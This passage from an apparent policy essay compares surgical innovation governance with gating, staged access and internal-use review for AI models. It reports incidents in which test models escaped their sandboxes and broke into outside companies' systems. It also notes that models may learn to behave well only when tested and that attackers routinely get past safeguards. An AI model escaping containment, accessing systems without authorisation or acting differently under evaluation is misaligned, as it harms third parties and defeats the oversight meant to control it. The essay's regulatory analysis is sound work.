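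Castro objects that a gate in one country does not stop developers elsewhere from publishing similar models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. This limits what a gate can achieve, but a delay is still useful because defenders can fix many security flaws in a few months.

### People who never agreed to the risk

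A patient who has a new operation takes most of the risk and may also benefit. If she understands how little surgeons know about the operation, she can reasonably accept a danger that would be unacceptable for patients in general. But if someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients bear much of the risk without having agreed to it, and the user's consent does not protect them.

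Consent still has some value when the risk falls on the user, as it does with flattery. A developer could tell early users what it is unsure about, as NICE asks surgeons to do with patients. When the risk falls on other people, their lack of consent strengthens the case for outside review. Sexton's examples of cars and nuclear technology fit this problem better than surgery does, because both can injure people who never chose to use them.

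Surgery also has no adversary searching for the patient or instrument position most likely to cause a complication. The *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, that chance is about 7%. Testing each attack once would then show the safeguards holding about 93% of the time, which understates the risk from attackers who can keep trying.

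A surgeon's complication rate usually falls with experience, but misuse of a model may rise as attackers learn and share what works. Red-teaming helps because the testers behave like attackers, though Carpenter and Ezell note that a model may learn in training to behave well when tested. Developers therefore have to keep testing after release. They can also restrict the most dangerous abilities to vetted users, much as a hospital restricts an operation to named surgeons. Besides checking competence, as the hospital does, developers have to judge what the user intends.

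### Months against years

Critics of approval often object that it is too slow. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often replaced within 10 to 15 months. It adds that, by some estimates, the FDA's delays in approving beta blockers, a treatment for high blood pressure, caused thousands of deaths a year. Delaying an AI model could also delay many useful applications at once, from reading medical scans to finding security flaws.

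Delay has drawbacks, but the two periods are not comparable. The 10 to 15 years run from a drug's discovery to its registration, so they include the research as well as the regulator's review. A gate also doesn't need to require a trial that lasts for years. Developers can run the same tests on a new version within days or weeks, and could start before they finish training it.

Some evaluation can also continue while the model changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) cites a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to update medical AI as part of a continuing trial, with constant monitoring. This resembles a tracker trial in surgery. For high-risk uses, the paper suggests first running the model alongside the existing process and recording its answers without acting on them.

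Faster tests don't help with harm that takes a long time to appear. If people become unhealthily dependent on a chatbot over a year, and the developer replaces the model after ten months, the evidence will arrive too late for that model, which is another example of Buxton's law. A study of the old model can still be useful if the next one behaves in much the same way, but someone has to check that it does.

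### Harm before release

Surgeons can prepare for an operation's first patient without putting any patient at risk, but testing an AI model is not always as safe. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because it covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes this kind of safety test.

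*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, records another case, in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems between April and July because the test environments were set up incorrectly.

Developers also use new models internally long before anyone else can. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal versions may have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems than public ones. Drug companies must send the FDA detailed plans before they test a drug on people, but most AI rules take full effect only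 at release.

But a gate can come earlier, at internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most, "deploy" could be read to include internal use. OpenAI has already staged internal use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that OpenAI paused a long-running model after monitoring revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed, then gave some staff access again. Unlike a hospital's new-procedure committee, which mainly protects the hospital's own patients, a gate on internal use also has to protect people outside the company.

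### How far AI's advantages go

Identical copies of a model may still behave differently when given different instructions, documents or tools. If a company can switch 20 tools on or off, there are more than a million combinations. Testing the model alone is a little like testing a surgeon without the ward. Companies that adapt a model could test their own version, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that these companies may lack the developer's expertise and information. Having identical copies helps most when a regulator tests the model with the same tools and permissions that people will use.

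Repeated tests of an AI system take little effort only if a computer can reliably mark the answers. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it may not be able to mark advice to a grieving person. Surgeons have few cases, but they can usually see what happened to the patient.

A developer's central logs can be more complete than any surgical registry. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* used ordinary traffic to estimate that a new model gave unsatisfactory answers 65% to 80% less often across several mental health topics. But a registry would also record how the patients fared, which a conversation log usually can't show. A developer's logs also don't cover downloaded models.

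Fast rollback works for all users of a hosted model, whatever their prompts. It stops further harm but doesn't undo the effects of advice someone has already followed or repair a system an attacker has entered. Rollback also becomes more disruptive as businesses rely more on the model.

### What transfers

| Part of surgical governance | Does it transfer? | Reason, or change needed |
|---|---|---|
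| A dated log of every change and the reason for it | As it is | Small changes can add up in a model as they can in an operation |
| Publishing early results, good or bad | As it is | Other developers can look for the same fault |
| Review by someone who doesn't profit from the result | As it is | The inventor has the same conflict of interest |
| Stopping rules fixed in advance | As it is | Everyone knows what would cause a halt and what would end it |
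| Stages with growing numbers of patients | With changes | Increase the model's permissions in stages too; finish all stages before publishing weights |
| Separate guidance for each procedure and patient group | With changes | Review the underlying model, then each high-risk use |
| Registries | With changes | Record harm to outsiders as well as users |
| Credentialing | With changes | Check what users intend as well as their skill |
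| Hospital committees | With changes | Review internal use before it starts, with members from outside the company |
| Randomised trials | Partly | Use them for benefits and for common harms to users, but not for rare disasters |
| Patient consent | Only for risks to the user | Nobody can consent on a stranger's behalf |
| Waiting until a procedure is in use before assessing it, as NICE does | No | Millions of people may be using the model by then |
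| Slow spread from surgeon to surgeon | No | A model has no such natural limit, so the gate has to provide one |

Even some opponents of FDA-style approval support stopping rules. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, considers such approval deeply flawed but thinks the American government's handling of Claude Fable 5 was in some ways worse, because it followed no clear public standard. Under a formal process, the government would at least have to give technical reasons, and Congress could require it to publish them and allow appeals.

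Reviewing internal use earlier is probably the hardest change to make, because outsiders can't see what they are supposed to regulate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions a suggestion to borrow from the oversight of new medical devices, nuclear reactor research and work on dangerous germs. Oversight of germ research may be the best model for reviewing internal use, since a laboratory accident can harm people outside the laboratory.

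### What would change this sorting

The case for staged access depends on early users revealing faults before everyone has the model. Researchers could collect the serious faults that developers found after general release and check how many were visible in the narrower stages. If most were not, as the GPT-4o fault was not visible in the measures OpenAI used, adding stages would help little until developers chose better outcomes to measure.

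Open-weight models could go through much the same stages as hosted ones if their safeguards survived retraining. Casper and colleagues describe attempts to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Some experiments greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. If independent teams with plenty of computing power tried to restore the dangerous abilities and failed, that would be convincing evidence that the safeguards survive retraining.

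Randomised trials would deserve a bigger role if their results predicted real harm. Researchers could test this by checking whether the models that help people most in trials of planning an attack are later used more often in real attacks, after adjusting for how many people use each model. Better forecasts of rare failures would also let tests before release replace some of the staging, but those forecasts would have to stay accurate when attackers change their methods.

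Each use of a model might not need its own review if the model's failure rate in one product reliably predicted its rate in others. Developers could test this by running the same model with different tools and users and comparing the failure rates.

For internal use, the missing evidence is a count of incidents. When KQED reported on the OpenAI case, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. If every developer had to report such escapes, including harmless ones, a regulator could calculate how often they happen per test. A very low rate across all developers would weaken the case for reviewing models before internal use, provided an independent party had confirmed that the reports were complete.
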